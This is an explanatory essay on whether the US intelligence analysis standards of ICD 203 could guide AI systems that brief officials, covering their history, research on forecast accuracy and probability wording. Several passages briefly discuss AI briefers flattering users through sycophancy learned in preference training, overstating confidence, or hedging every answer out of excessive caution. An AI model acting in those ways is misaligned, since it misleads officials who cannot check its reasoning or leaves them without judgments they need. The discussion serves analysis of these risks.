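# Intelligence analysis standards as a model for AI systems advising officials

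## What are intelligence analysis standards, and why apply them to AI?

Intelligence analysis standards are written rules for the people who study foreign governments, armies and armed groups on behalf of officials. They cover how an analyst describes sources, words a forecast, and separates what a source reported from what the analyst concluded. The best-known set is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which US intelligence agencies must follow. Governments now use language models for parts of the same work, so the rules could also guide the conduct of an AI briefer, meaning an AI system that prepares or delivers analysis for a public official, alone or with a human analyst.

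Intelligence analysis standards suit readers who must act on a report they cannot verify. Suppose a minister must decide today whether to evacuate an embassy, and the decision depends on what a foreign cabinet will do next week. She has twenty minutes and a page and a half of analysis. She does not read the language and cannot question the informant who was in the cabinet room. Even the outcome may not show whether the analysis was good. If the analyst put the chance of a coup at 70% and no coup happened, the analyst may have misjudged the situation, or the less likely outcome may simply have occurred. But the minister can check whether the analyst gives sources for the claims, states how certain they are, and explains what would change their mind.

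An analyst reads raw material, such as agents' reports, intercepted messages, satellite images and newspapers, and writes a judgment. Colleagues and managers review the draft, and the version they release is called a finished product, as opposed to a raw report from a single source. A briefer takes the product to the official and answers questions about it, as in the US president's daily intelligence briefing. The official is the customer, the trade's word for anyone who receives an analysis and may act on it. An AI briefer can do both the analyst's and the briefer's jobs in one exchange. It answers the official's question and any follow-ups, and no one reviews its answers before the official reads them.

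### How the rules arose

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had served in US wartime intelligence, wrote the American profession's founding text, *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). He treated intelligence as a kind of scholarship with a duty to be useful, and worried that analysts too far from policymakers would answer questions nobody had asked, while those too close would drift into writing in support of a policy. Kent went on to run the CIA's Office of National Estimates, and his push for a professional literature led to the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Individual agencies developed their own guidance over the following decades, but they adopted common standards only after a large public failure.

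That failure was the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons programmes. A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' most formal joint judgment. In this one, they stated without qualification that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003, and inspectors found no stockpiles. In July 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that most of the major judgments overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it, and that the agencies had not adequately explained their uncertainties to policymakers.

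An official reading the estimate could hardly have detected its worst flaws. The claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied largely on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball. German intelligence handled him, and the CIA had not questioned him itself. Most agencies judged that a set of aluminium tubes were centrifuge parts, but the Energy Department thought they probably had another use. The estimate recorded that dissent but did not change its conclusion.

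In December 2004, Congress passed an intelligence reform act that created a Director of National Intelligence over the separate agencies. Part of the act, now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, requires the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and sound in its tradecraft, or working methods. The act also gave analysts in the director's office an official they could go to with complaints of bias or politicization, which means bending analysis to fit a policy or to tell readers what they want to hear.

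The first ICD 203 followed on 21 June 2007. The director at the time, J.M. McConnell, instructed analysts and managers not to distort an assessment to support a policy, a political viewpoint or an audience, according to the Federation of American Scientists' notice *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. James Clapper, a later director, signed a new version on 2 January 2015. Later amendments made the analytic ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints, more independent, and required annual training in the standards. The training rule comes from an act of December 2022. According to the statutory notes on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal law, that act's provisions lapse in December 2027. The directive has no expiry date.

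Britain drew a similar lesson from the same war. After Lord Butler's 2004 review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, the government created a new post in the Cabinet Office. Its holder, now called the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, sets common standards for analysts across departments.

### What ICD 203 contains

The text in force is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as amended; ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Its five overall standards follow the 2004 act closely:

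- **Objectivity:** analysts examine their own assumptions and take contrary information seriously.
- **Political independence:** nobody shapes a judgment to suit an audience, an agenda or a policy.
- **Timeliness:** the analysis arrives while the customer can still act on it.
- **All available sources:** analysts use whatever relevant information exists and identify the critical gaps.
- **Tradecraft:** the product meets the nine tradecraft standards.

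Those nine are the working rules. In plain words, an analyst should:

1. Describe where the information comes from and how far to trust it.
2. State how likely a judgment is to be true, how solid its basis is, and why doubt remains.
3. Keep reported information apart from assumptions and judgments.
4. Identify and assess plausible alternative explanations or outcomes.
5. Address what matters to the customer and what the analysis implies.
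6. Put the main message first and support it with clear, consistent reasoning.
7. Explain whether the judgment has changed since earlier products, and why.
8. Make the most accurate judgment possible, without avoiding hard calls.
9. Use maps, tables and other visuals where they convey the point better than prose.

Several of these rules seem to address mistakes made in 2002. A proper source description would have exposed the dependence on Curveball, and a serious analysis of alternatives would have given more weight to the Energy Department's view of the tubes. The eighth rule guards against excessive caution. Analysts have a strong incentive to hedge after a scandal, but ODNI forbids them to avoid difficult judgments merely to lower the risk of being wrong. An AI model would break this rule if it answered every question about a foreign government by saying that prediction is hard, just as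 it would break the second rule by claiming confidence it lacked.

The directive lets analysts adapt the standards to a product's purpose, sources, deadline and customers, so a two-paragraph crisis update need not look like a fifty-page estimate. Other parts are rigid, including the table of probability terms. Agencies must also grade their products against the standards. The DoD Inspector General (2023), the US defence department's internal watchdog, found that three military intelligence organisations ran the evaluation boards the directive calls for, and that a fourth, US Cyber Command, ran them voluntarily.

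ICD 203 does not mention AI, but its standards apply to analytic products regardless of who or what drafted them, so they already cover a report that a model writes inside the CIA. They do not cover a commercial chatbot's answer to a minister, or analysis that a civil servant in a trade or health ministry requests from one. Intelligence agencies still have to work out how to make a model comply with the standards, while other institutions would first have to adopt them.

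### AI in the analyst's work

On 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave a rare public account of the agency's AI plans at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group concerned with AI and national security. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report. He said that in the coming years it would build AI "coworkers" into analysts' platforms to flag trends, help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

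"It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said of the coworker. That limit will be hard to maintain. Key judgments are the conclusions at the start of a product, the part a busy customer is most likely to read. Drafting one means choosing a main message and a likelihood, so an analyst who edits a model's draft starts from the model's conclusion. Using AI to check compliance with the standards is also somewhat circular if the same model wrote the draft.

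Press accounts differ on human involvement in the first report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written with no human involvement, whereas Defense One reported only that the agency had used AI to generate it. Government Executive (2026) noted that humans would stay in the process for the planned coworkers. This difference matters for the second tradecraft standard, under which a product conveys the analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgment. If an analyst reviewed and adopted the report, someone could answer for the confidence it expressed. It is unclear whose confidence the customer was reading if nobody did. Neither Defense One nor Semafor gave the report's subject or recipients, so its importance is hard to gauge, and it could have been a routine summary.

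Adoption has continued since then. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, told an industry audience on 30 June 2026 that "widespread adoption of AI" was changing how the agency works (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He promised to take "smart risks" and correct course along the way, and gave a six-month target for most technology purchases, which had once taken up to two years before a security assessment began. He added that only people can decide which path to follow. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, wants AI to sift data far faster than its analysts, who take days or weeks.

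Intelligence professionals have started to ask how AI affects their methods. Gerald McMahon's June 2024 paper for the Belfer Center, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, was an early attempt to work out how analysts could meet the existing standards while using AI tools, and it also proposed amendments to the standards. In January 2025 the director's office issued a separate directive on artificial intelligence, ICD 505, which is listed in FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*. More recently Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warned in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the agencies could become obsolete without far-reaching change.

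Some officials consult AI directly instead of going through an analyst. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. Earlier that year, New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. None of this involved secret intelligence, and much of it was trivial, but the question about small businesses was a request for analysis that a civil servant would once have provided in a signed note.

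### How a language model learns what to answer

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. This first stage of training gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of treating users. Developers supply much of that through preference training, which trains the model to produce answers that raters prefer. A rater is a person, or a model standing in for one, who compares or scores answers. In a common version, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many thousands of these choices, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that predicts raters' preferences by giving each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, a standard formula gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers A as 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give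 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

This procedure rewards accuracy only as far as raters notice and reward it. For mathematics and code, developers can also train on problems whose answers a computer can check. Claims about a foreign cabinet's intentions can't be checked this way, at least until events show whether they were right. A rater comparing two briefings on the subject is in roughly the same position as the minister at the start, with no way to check the basis for either one. If raters like firm conclusions, a firm conclusion will score higher whether or not the evidence supports it.

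### The case for the analogy, and its limits

The strongest reason for applying the analysts' rules to AI comes from a definition of intelligence that a counterintelligence analyst published in *Studies in Intelligence* under the pen name William Martin. In *AI and expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as fundamentally a delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret the world for them so that they can reduce uncertainty and gain an advantage. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person, so the service recruits sources, takes satellite photographs and interprets what it collects.

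On this view, tradecraft standards let someone delegate perception and reasoning to others and know roughly how far to rely on the results. Using an AI model adds another layer of delegation. When an analyst has a model read ten thousand intercepts and report what matters, the analyst becomes a customer too, and needs to know which statements came from the intercepts and which the model inferred. A reader who cannot check the work needs to see its sources, uncertainties and alternatives, whether a person or a program wrote it.

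A model might serve an official better than a human analyst in one respect. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, finished intelligence products usually leave out the hypotheses analysts considered and the source biases they weighed, because recording everything used to be impractical. AI tools could record each step and let customers search the record. That would take the third and fourth tradecraft standards further than any human office has, provided the record accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

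The argument from delegation supports applying to AI the rules that work by informing the reader. It gives less support to rules that work by shaping the writer, such as objectivity and political independence, because those depend on facts about human analysts that have no clear counterpart in a model.

Unlike models, analysts have salaries and reputations to protect, so agencies can reward them for following the standards. In the 2022 act, Congress ordered the agencies' heads of analysis to report how compliance with ICD 203 counts in performance evaluations, merit pay, bonuses and promotions. But superiors can also use analysts' careers to pressure them. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argued that US intelligence officers are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that silence is the only way to keep their jobs. A model can't be threatened with dismissal, but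 its incentives come from training, and preference training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to shift the answer towards what the user appears to believe or want. The people who set the training and pick the raters would then face the pressure that analysts once did.

Models also lack professional memory. An analyst who has followed one country for ten years remembers which source proved unreliable and how it felt to be wrong about the last election. A model typically starts each conversation with no record of the previous one unless its operator supplies it. This makes it harder to apply the seventh tradecraft standard, on explaining changes of judgment. A human office should revise a forecast only because of new information or different reasoning, but a model's forecast may change when the agency installs a newer version, even if nothing in the world has changed. An operator can keep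 judgments consistent by storing past ones and feeding them back to the model, but the customer would still need to be told when a software update caused a change.

The last difference is that an analyst writes for a small circle of officials with known responsibilities, while a commercial model answers a much larger public that includes ministers, students and people choosing a laptop. Most of these users want a recommendation, but ICD 203 bars analysts from shaping their work to promote a policy recommendation. Rules written for advising officials would therefore have to apply only in some conversations, and the model or its operator would have to determine which ones.

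Shared use also weakens the independent analysis on which the standards depend. ODNI requires agencies to tell the customer about significant differences between them, which helps only if different people have examined the evidence independently. The Energy Department could dissent on the aluminium tubes in 2002 because it had its own specialists. If the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the intelligence service all put the question to the same model, their papers may agree only because they share a source. Ellis wants the CIA to buy from several AI vendors so that no single company can constrain its operations. Using different models could also help preserve independent analysis, although models trained on much of the same text may still make the same mistakes.

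## Do the standards make human analysis better?

The case for holding an AI briefer to ICD 203 assumes that the directive works for people. That could mean that analysts write differently because of it, that their judgments are right more often, or that officials make better decisions. One of these effects doesn't guarantee the next, since a report can describe its sources perfectly and still get the future wrong, and a minister can ignore an accurate forecast. There is fairly good evidence on writing, little on accuracy and almost none on decisions.

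### Writing

Two years before the directive, Johnston's *Analytic Culture in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2005) found that American analysts had no standard method. Most often they brainstormed a little from earlier analysis, which biased them towards confirming what their office already believed. Agencies now teach the standards in training courses and stress them at several layers of editorial review, according to Zulauf's *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*.

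Products' grades under the directive have risen. The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff, reported that the nine tradecraft standards had steadily improved analytic rigour, which ODNI and agency evaluators measured on a four-point scale. Some scholars reply that marginal gains may not be enough for a more complicated world, and others that such elementary rules can contribute little. *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) found faults in the scale itself. Evaluators also grade products against the same rules that analysts have learned to follow, so higher grades are good evidence of compliance but not of anything else.

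The US Army provides a rough comparison with analysts who don't follow the standards. According to War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition*, Army intelligence never adopted them, and its analysts are less proficient in tradecraft than their civilian counterparts. But people who haven't learned a set of rules will naturally be worse at applying them, so this doesn't show whether Army analysts are wrong more often.

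James Marchio joined ODNI's standards office as a senior evaluator in 2006 and later led the 2014 rewrite of ICD 203. His *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026) traces the directive back to the Product Review Division, a small unit that began grading finished intelligence systematically in late 1974. Its reviewers faulted one article that seemed to overstate the loss of government control in China. They faulted another, on possible new tunnels under the Korean demilitarised zone, for relying on a low-level defector who, by the article's own account, might not have known what he was talking about. The Curveball affair, three decades later, was a much more serious case of relying on a doubtful source.

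The unit published its findings in a journal that ran for three issues, from February 1975 to August 1976. Its deputy chief had complained that some colleagues found the unit as welcome as tax collectors. By December 1978 an internal report had concluded that the agencies had no common system for evaluating their products. The idea returned only after the 2004 reform act, when ODNI's new standards office adopted many of the same criteria, such as relevance, rigour and timeliness.

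Marchio thinks that agencies might have avoided the Iraq failure, or at least the tradecraft errors behind it, if the reforms of the 1970s had survived. That is plausible but impossible to test. The old unit's full criteria and its product evaluations are still classified, so outsiders cannot compare ratings from the 1970s with those from after 2007 to see how much quality improved. Marchio also could not establish whether the unit's feedback ever reached working analysts. He is more persuasive on how easily review programmes collapse. ODNI's standards office has met resistance from agencies, challenges to its evaluators' qualifications and sharp staff cuts, much as its predecessor did.

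Tucker (2008), a former colleague of Marchio's in that office, cited the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran to show what the standards could accomplish. One estimate chosen by someone who helped run the system can only illustrate the claim that the standards improve analysis.

### Accuracy

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, tested the forecasts of a Canadian government unit that writes assessments for the Privy Council Office and other senior officials. They took all 3,881 judgments that 15 analysts on the Middle East and Africa had made in reports between March 2005 and December 2011. Of these, 2,315 were plain forecasts rather than explanations or statements of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". The analysts had given most of these forecasts a numerical probability, on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10 out of 10, in internal versions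 of the reports that customers did not see. Two outside experts recorded what had happened. Mandel and Barnes scored the 1,514 forecasts that remained after they removed those without numbers or clear outcomes and a few others.

They looked at two qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match outcomes, so events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster needs both. Someone who knows that 40% of coups succeed and gives every coup a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular coup will succeed.

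The Brier score combines the two. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, averaged over all forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The average splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

For the Canadian forecasts, the score was 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. The first number is the score the analysts would have earned by giving the overall frequency of events every time. The second is the amount their knowledge took off that score, about three-quarters of it. By a simpler measure, 94% of the forecasts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't.

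Most of the remaining calibration error came from underconfidence, meaning that the analysts' forecasts were closer to 50% than their accuracy justified. Mandel and Barnes found they could correct much of this by moving every forecast away from 50%, replacing a stated probability *f* with *f*^*a* / (*f*^*a* + (1 − *f*)^*a*). With the best value of *a*, 2.2, a forecast of 75% becomes about 92%. When the corrected forecasts were rounded to the unit's own scale, the typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes warned other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own forecasts, and noted that customers who already read "likely" as "very likely" would be adjusting forecasts that had already been corrected.

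People usually become overconfident on hard questions, but these analysts became more underconfident when questions were harder or mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the cause is a professional norm of caution, which analysts learn from having to defend their work to sceptical managers and readers. Few forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, so the analysts weren't simply avoiding a judgment.

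The study provides no direct evidence about ICD 203, because the directive binds American agencies and the study had no comparison group of similar analysts working without rules. Some of the Canadian unit's practices did resemble the American standards. It used a fixed scale of probability, kept forecasts apart from explanations, stayed neutral on policy and had managers review each judgment. Any of these practices might explain the results, as might the analysts' expertise. Mandel and Barnes contrast their figures with those from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. The best experts' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts' forecasts. This comparison overstates the analysts' advantage by an unknown amount, because Tetlock set his experts' questions, while the analysts mostly made forecasts that arose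 from their own reports.

In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts, of which they could score 2,013, and again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence. Forecasts in the key judgments were as accurate as the rest, which makes it less likely that the analysts did well simply because their forecasts were easy. The study still doesn't isolate the effect of any rule.

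The study does indirectly support one of the American standards. About a third of the plain forecasts couldn't be scored cleanly, either because the analyst had written "could" or "might" or because the analyst had defined the event too loosely for anyone to say whether it had occurred. ODNI tells analysts to make the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clear, partly so that others can later check whether the judgment was accurate. Following that rule lets the office find out how good its forecasts are, though it may not improve them. If an AI briefer followed the rule, its operator could score its forecasts in the same way.

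### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Researchers have run experiments on one part of tradecraft, the structured techniques that analysts use to check their own thinking. The best known of these is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) deals with analysts' common fault of fitting new information into the picture they already have. ACH is meant to make them ask whether that picture is wrong.

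Suppose that a country has moved troops to its neighbour's border. An analyst using ACH would:

1. List the possible explanations, say an exercise, an attempt at intimidation and a planned invasion.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark in each cell how consistent the item is with the hypothesis.
4. Set aside evidence that fits everything. Tanks near the border fit all three explanations and so can't separate them, whereas stocks of fresh blood in field hospitals fit an invasion much better than an exercise.
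5. Count only the inconsistent evidence against each hypothesis, reject those with the most, and favour the one with the least.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a crucial item or assumption turned out to be false.
7. Name future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

The main idea of the method, in its fifth step, is that one solid contradiction can be enough to reject a hypothesis. Accumulating supporting evidence proves little, because a wrong hypothesis can also be consistent with a great deal of evidence.

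The count leaves out how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. Suppose that 5% of such build-ups end in invasion and 95% are exercises, and that the evidence is four times as likely before an invasion as before an exercise. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the starting odds of 5 to 95 by four. The result is 20 to 95, or a 17% chance of invasion, but an ACH table would favour invasion because the evidence fits it better.

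Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 working analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to receive a half-day of training in ACH and then use it, while the others worked however they liked. Everyone had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke. Because the researchers supplied all the probabilities, there was a right answer, the Conda tribe, which had a 46% probability. The population shares mattered a great deal, because on the 12 facts alone Conda and the tiny Acanda tribe come out roughly level.

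| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence separated the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

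(The smaller totals leave out analysts whose answers did not allow the comparison.)

The training changed how analysts worked, in several ways that a supervisor would welcome, but did not detectably improve their answers. Guessing at random would have produced about six correct choices out of 25. Only five of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, and just one applied the scoring consistently from one item to the next. In a separate report on the same experiment, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that the ACH group's probabilities were slightly less accurate than the control group's. The researchers cut the error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging across analysts.

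A defender of ACH could fairly object that the puzzle was artificial. The analysts were given the hypotheses, so the study could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would have missed, which may be its greatest use. The analysts also had only 14 months' experience on average. Dhami and her colleagues reply that a method that fails on clean data is unlikely to do better on the messier data of real problems. That seems right for weighing evidence, but less so for generating hypotheses.

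Martha Whitesmith (2019) tested whether ACH reduces serial-position effects, the tendency to give information more or less weight depending on when it is received. In an intelligence scenario, she found that it reduced neither these effects nor confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. She points out that many published experiments on these biases used fewer than 50 people, and that a small sample doesn't by itself make a study too weak. Still, a null result from a small group is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a modest one. Her review of earlier experiments, *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, found no compelling evidence that these biases work differently in intelligence than elsewhere. The amount of information, reliance on memory and accountability probably affect them, so an office might gain more from changing working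 conditions than from teaching another technique.

Other tests are smaller, and their results are more mixed. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment with 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among novices but not among those with analytic experience.

In 2018, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued more generally that structured techniques counter a bias in one direction and that nobody measures whether they overcorrect. A technique that reduces overconfidence might produce underconfidence, and the Canadian forecasts suggest that some analysts are already underconfident. They also doubted that breaking a problem into dozens of small ratings makes judgment more reliable, since each rating is another chance to be inconsistent. The erratic scoring in the British experiment supports this doubt.

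The agencies had done little to find out whether the standards improve analysis. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) complained that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation, and ran a pilot study based on interviews and a reading of intelligence products. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) proposed combining the techniques with forecasting methods.

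The best defence of structured techniques is Gustafson's argument, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, that they are valuable mainly because they make reasoning transparent and open to review, even if gains in accuracy are modest. A colleague can look through a written table and find the weak cell. But this helps only if the analyst drew the conclusion from the table, and nine of the 25 trained British analysts reached conclusions that did not match their own tables.

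This counts against copying ACH into an AI briefer on reputation alone, but not against ICD 203's fourth standard, which requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives without prescribing ACH. Software could apply ACH's scoring rule the same way to every cell, which would remove the human inconsistency, but it would still ignore starting probabilities unless someone changed the rule.

### Compliance, caution and relevance

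Some practitioners think the standards now hinder analysis. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief praised their adoption after the Iraq failure but warned of "over-correction and ossification", with tradecraft becoming a bureaucratic performance detached from the mission. Its author noted that relevance to the decision-maker is fifth of the nine tradecraft standards and appears on the sixth page of an eight-page document, so readers might reasonably conclude that it was not a priority. The guidance on formatting endnotes rivals a publisher's style manual.

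The complaint about order is weak if taken literally, since ODNI numbers the standards without ranking them and lists timeliness among the broader principles that come before all nine. It is more convincing as a description of incentives. An evaluator can easily see that a source description is missing, but needs to know the customer's business to tell whether a product was worth writing, so analysts who want good grades will attend to the faults that are easy to see.

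A related worry is that the standards encourage hedging, because a nervous analyst can list uncertainties, assumptions and alternatives instead of committing to a judgment. But ODNI's directive forbids analysts to avoid hard judgments for fear of being wrong, and requires them to present every judgment that would be useful to the customer. An analyst who lists four possible outcomes without saying which is most likely breaks these rules, even if the work looks careful.

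That clause is harder to enforce than to write, because reviewers can't see a judgment that an analyst never made. The timid Canadian forecasts also show that analysts outside the American system can be too cautious. Within that system, Johnston described a risk-averse culture that put heavy emphasis on avoiding error even before the directive. So ICD 203 probably didn't create the habit, though there is no good evidence that it has cured it. An AI briefer could become too cautious in the same way if its developers reward it for each caveat and never penalise it for leaving out a conclusion.

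### Decisions

Even perfect analysis helps only if someone uses it. Mattis (2016), in *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis*, argued that the long effort to improve methods had distracted the agencies from the people who rely on intelligence to make decisions. In his view, these users matter more than the producers of intelligence, however good the tradecraft.

The most ambitious attempt to measure usefulness was discouraging. In 1973 William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, had his staff list the questions that mattered most to policymakers, and then tried to assess how well the agencies had answered them and at what cost. Marchio recounts that a Pentagon official objected almost immediately that the officers running the scheme were grading their own performance and that users had too little say. A draft report in January 1976 found that the agencies had satisfactorily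 answered about two-thirds of the questions, but that finding relied partly on those officers' subjective assessments. That July the officers agreed that the evaluation process should be ended for good.

Nearly all of the 18 US intelligence organisations now collect feedback from customers, according to Marchio, but ODNI does not combine the results. Even combined, they would mostly measure satisfaction, and an official may be most satisfied with a paper that agrees with him. A proper test would give officials the same problem with different briefings, some written to the standards and some not, and compare their decisions. It would have to judge those decisions by what the officials could have known at the time, because a sound decision can still turn out badly.

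## How should an AI briefer state likelihood and confidence?

Suppose a country imports much of its grain through a port in a neighbouring state, and relations between the two governments have soured. The trade minister asks an AI briefer whether the neighbour will close the port within 90 days. The briefer puts the probability at 60%. Its answer has to give that figure and indicate how solid the basis for it is.

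The second of the nine tradecraft standards covers both. When analysts state a likelihood, ODNI requires them to take their terms from this table:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
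| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts may use either set of terms but should avoid mixing them. A product that mixes them must include a note explaining that the paired terms mean the same thing. Neighbouring bands share an endpoint, so a forecast of exactly 80% could be "likely" or "very likely". Software that turned a model's numbers into words would need a rule for such cases.

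### What the minister needs to know

The minister can arrange for the grain to arrive by another route. That costs 7 million dollars whether or not the port closes, and it prevents all the damage if it does. If the port closes and she hasn't prepared, the loss is 10 million. When the probability of closure is *p*, doing nothing costs 10*p* million on average, so rerouting is worth the money when 10*p* is more than 7, which means *p* is above 70%. At 60%, doing nothing costs 6 million on average, so she shouldn't reroute the grain.

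If the briefer tells her only that closure is "likely", she knows that *p* is between 55% and 80%, and that the expected cost of doing nothing is between 5.5 and 8 million. The cost of the precautions falls inside that range, so she can't tell from the word alone whether to take them, though she could from the model's figure. She could assume the midpoint, 67.5%, and do nothing. That is the right choice here, but she would make the same choice if the model's figure were 75%, when she ought to prepare.

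The word "likely" would be enough if the precautions cost 3 million, because every probability in its band would justify them, or 9 million, because none would. But a briefer often doesn't know what a customer's options cost, and two customers reading the same paper may have different thresholds. A numerical probability lets each customer check whether it meets their own threshold.

### Words that mislead

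Without the table in front of them, readers give the same phrase a much wider range of meanings. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled a March 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

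A similar misunderstanding preceded the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He took that to mean favourable odds, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018).

Kent tried to fix the problem with a chart. He first chose 11 phrases and attached odds to them, then realised that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. His second version started from the numbers and had only five bands, centred on 93%, 75%, 50%, 30% and 7%. He reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled that no adjective should modify it.

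Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted the scheme. One of them said it gave language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that the poets had one telling argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer conveys it. He dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary. ODNI has since required American analysts to use one, though it can't make their readers interpret the terms as defined.

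Britain has its own scale, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out:

| Approximate probability | British term |
|---|---|
| Above 0 to 5% | remote chance |
| 10–20% | highly unlikely |
| 25–35% | unlikely |
| 40% to just under 50% | realistic possibility |
| 55–75% | likely or probable |
| 80–90% | highly likely |
| 95% to just under 100% | almost certain |

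The port forecast is "likely" on both scales, but a forecast of 40% is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The second phrase sounds more alarming, and it puts an adjective on "possibility", which Kent had forbidden. The British ranges have gaps between them, so a forecast rounded to the nearest five points never falls into two ranges, but a forecast of exactly 50% falls into none.

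A language model has learned from American and British documents, and from far more ordinary writing that follows neither scale, so its operator has to choose one scale and check that the model keeps to it. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), written for human analysts, require them to explain any probability language they use other than the British scale. The standards also ask for judgments that events could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a probability term and a timeframe. "The port may face disruption" is too vague to meet this standard, but "The government will likely close the port to foreign ships within 90 days" meets it if the briefer also explains whether a one-day closure would count.

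### Likelihood is not confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how strong the basis for that estimate is. Someone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about a foreign court case might also put the chance of a conviction at 50%, but with very low confidence.

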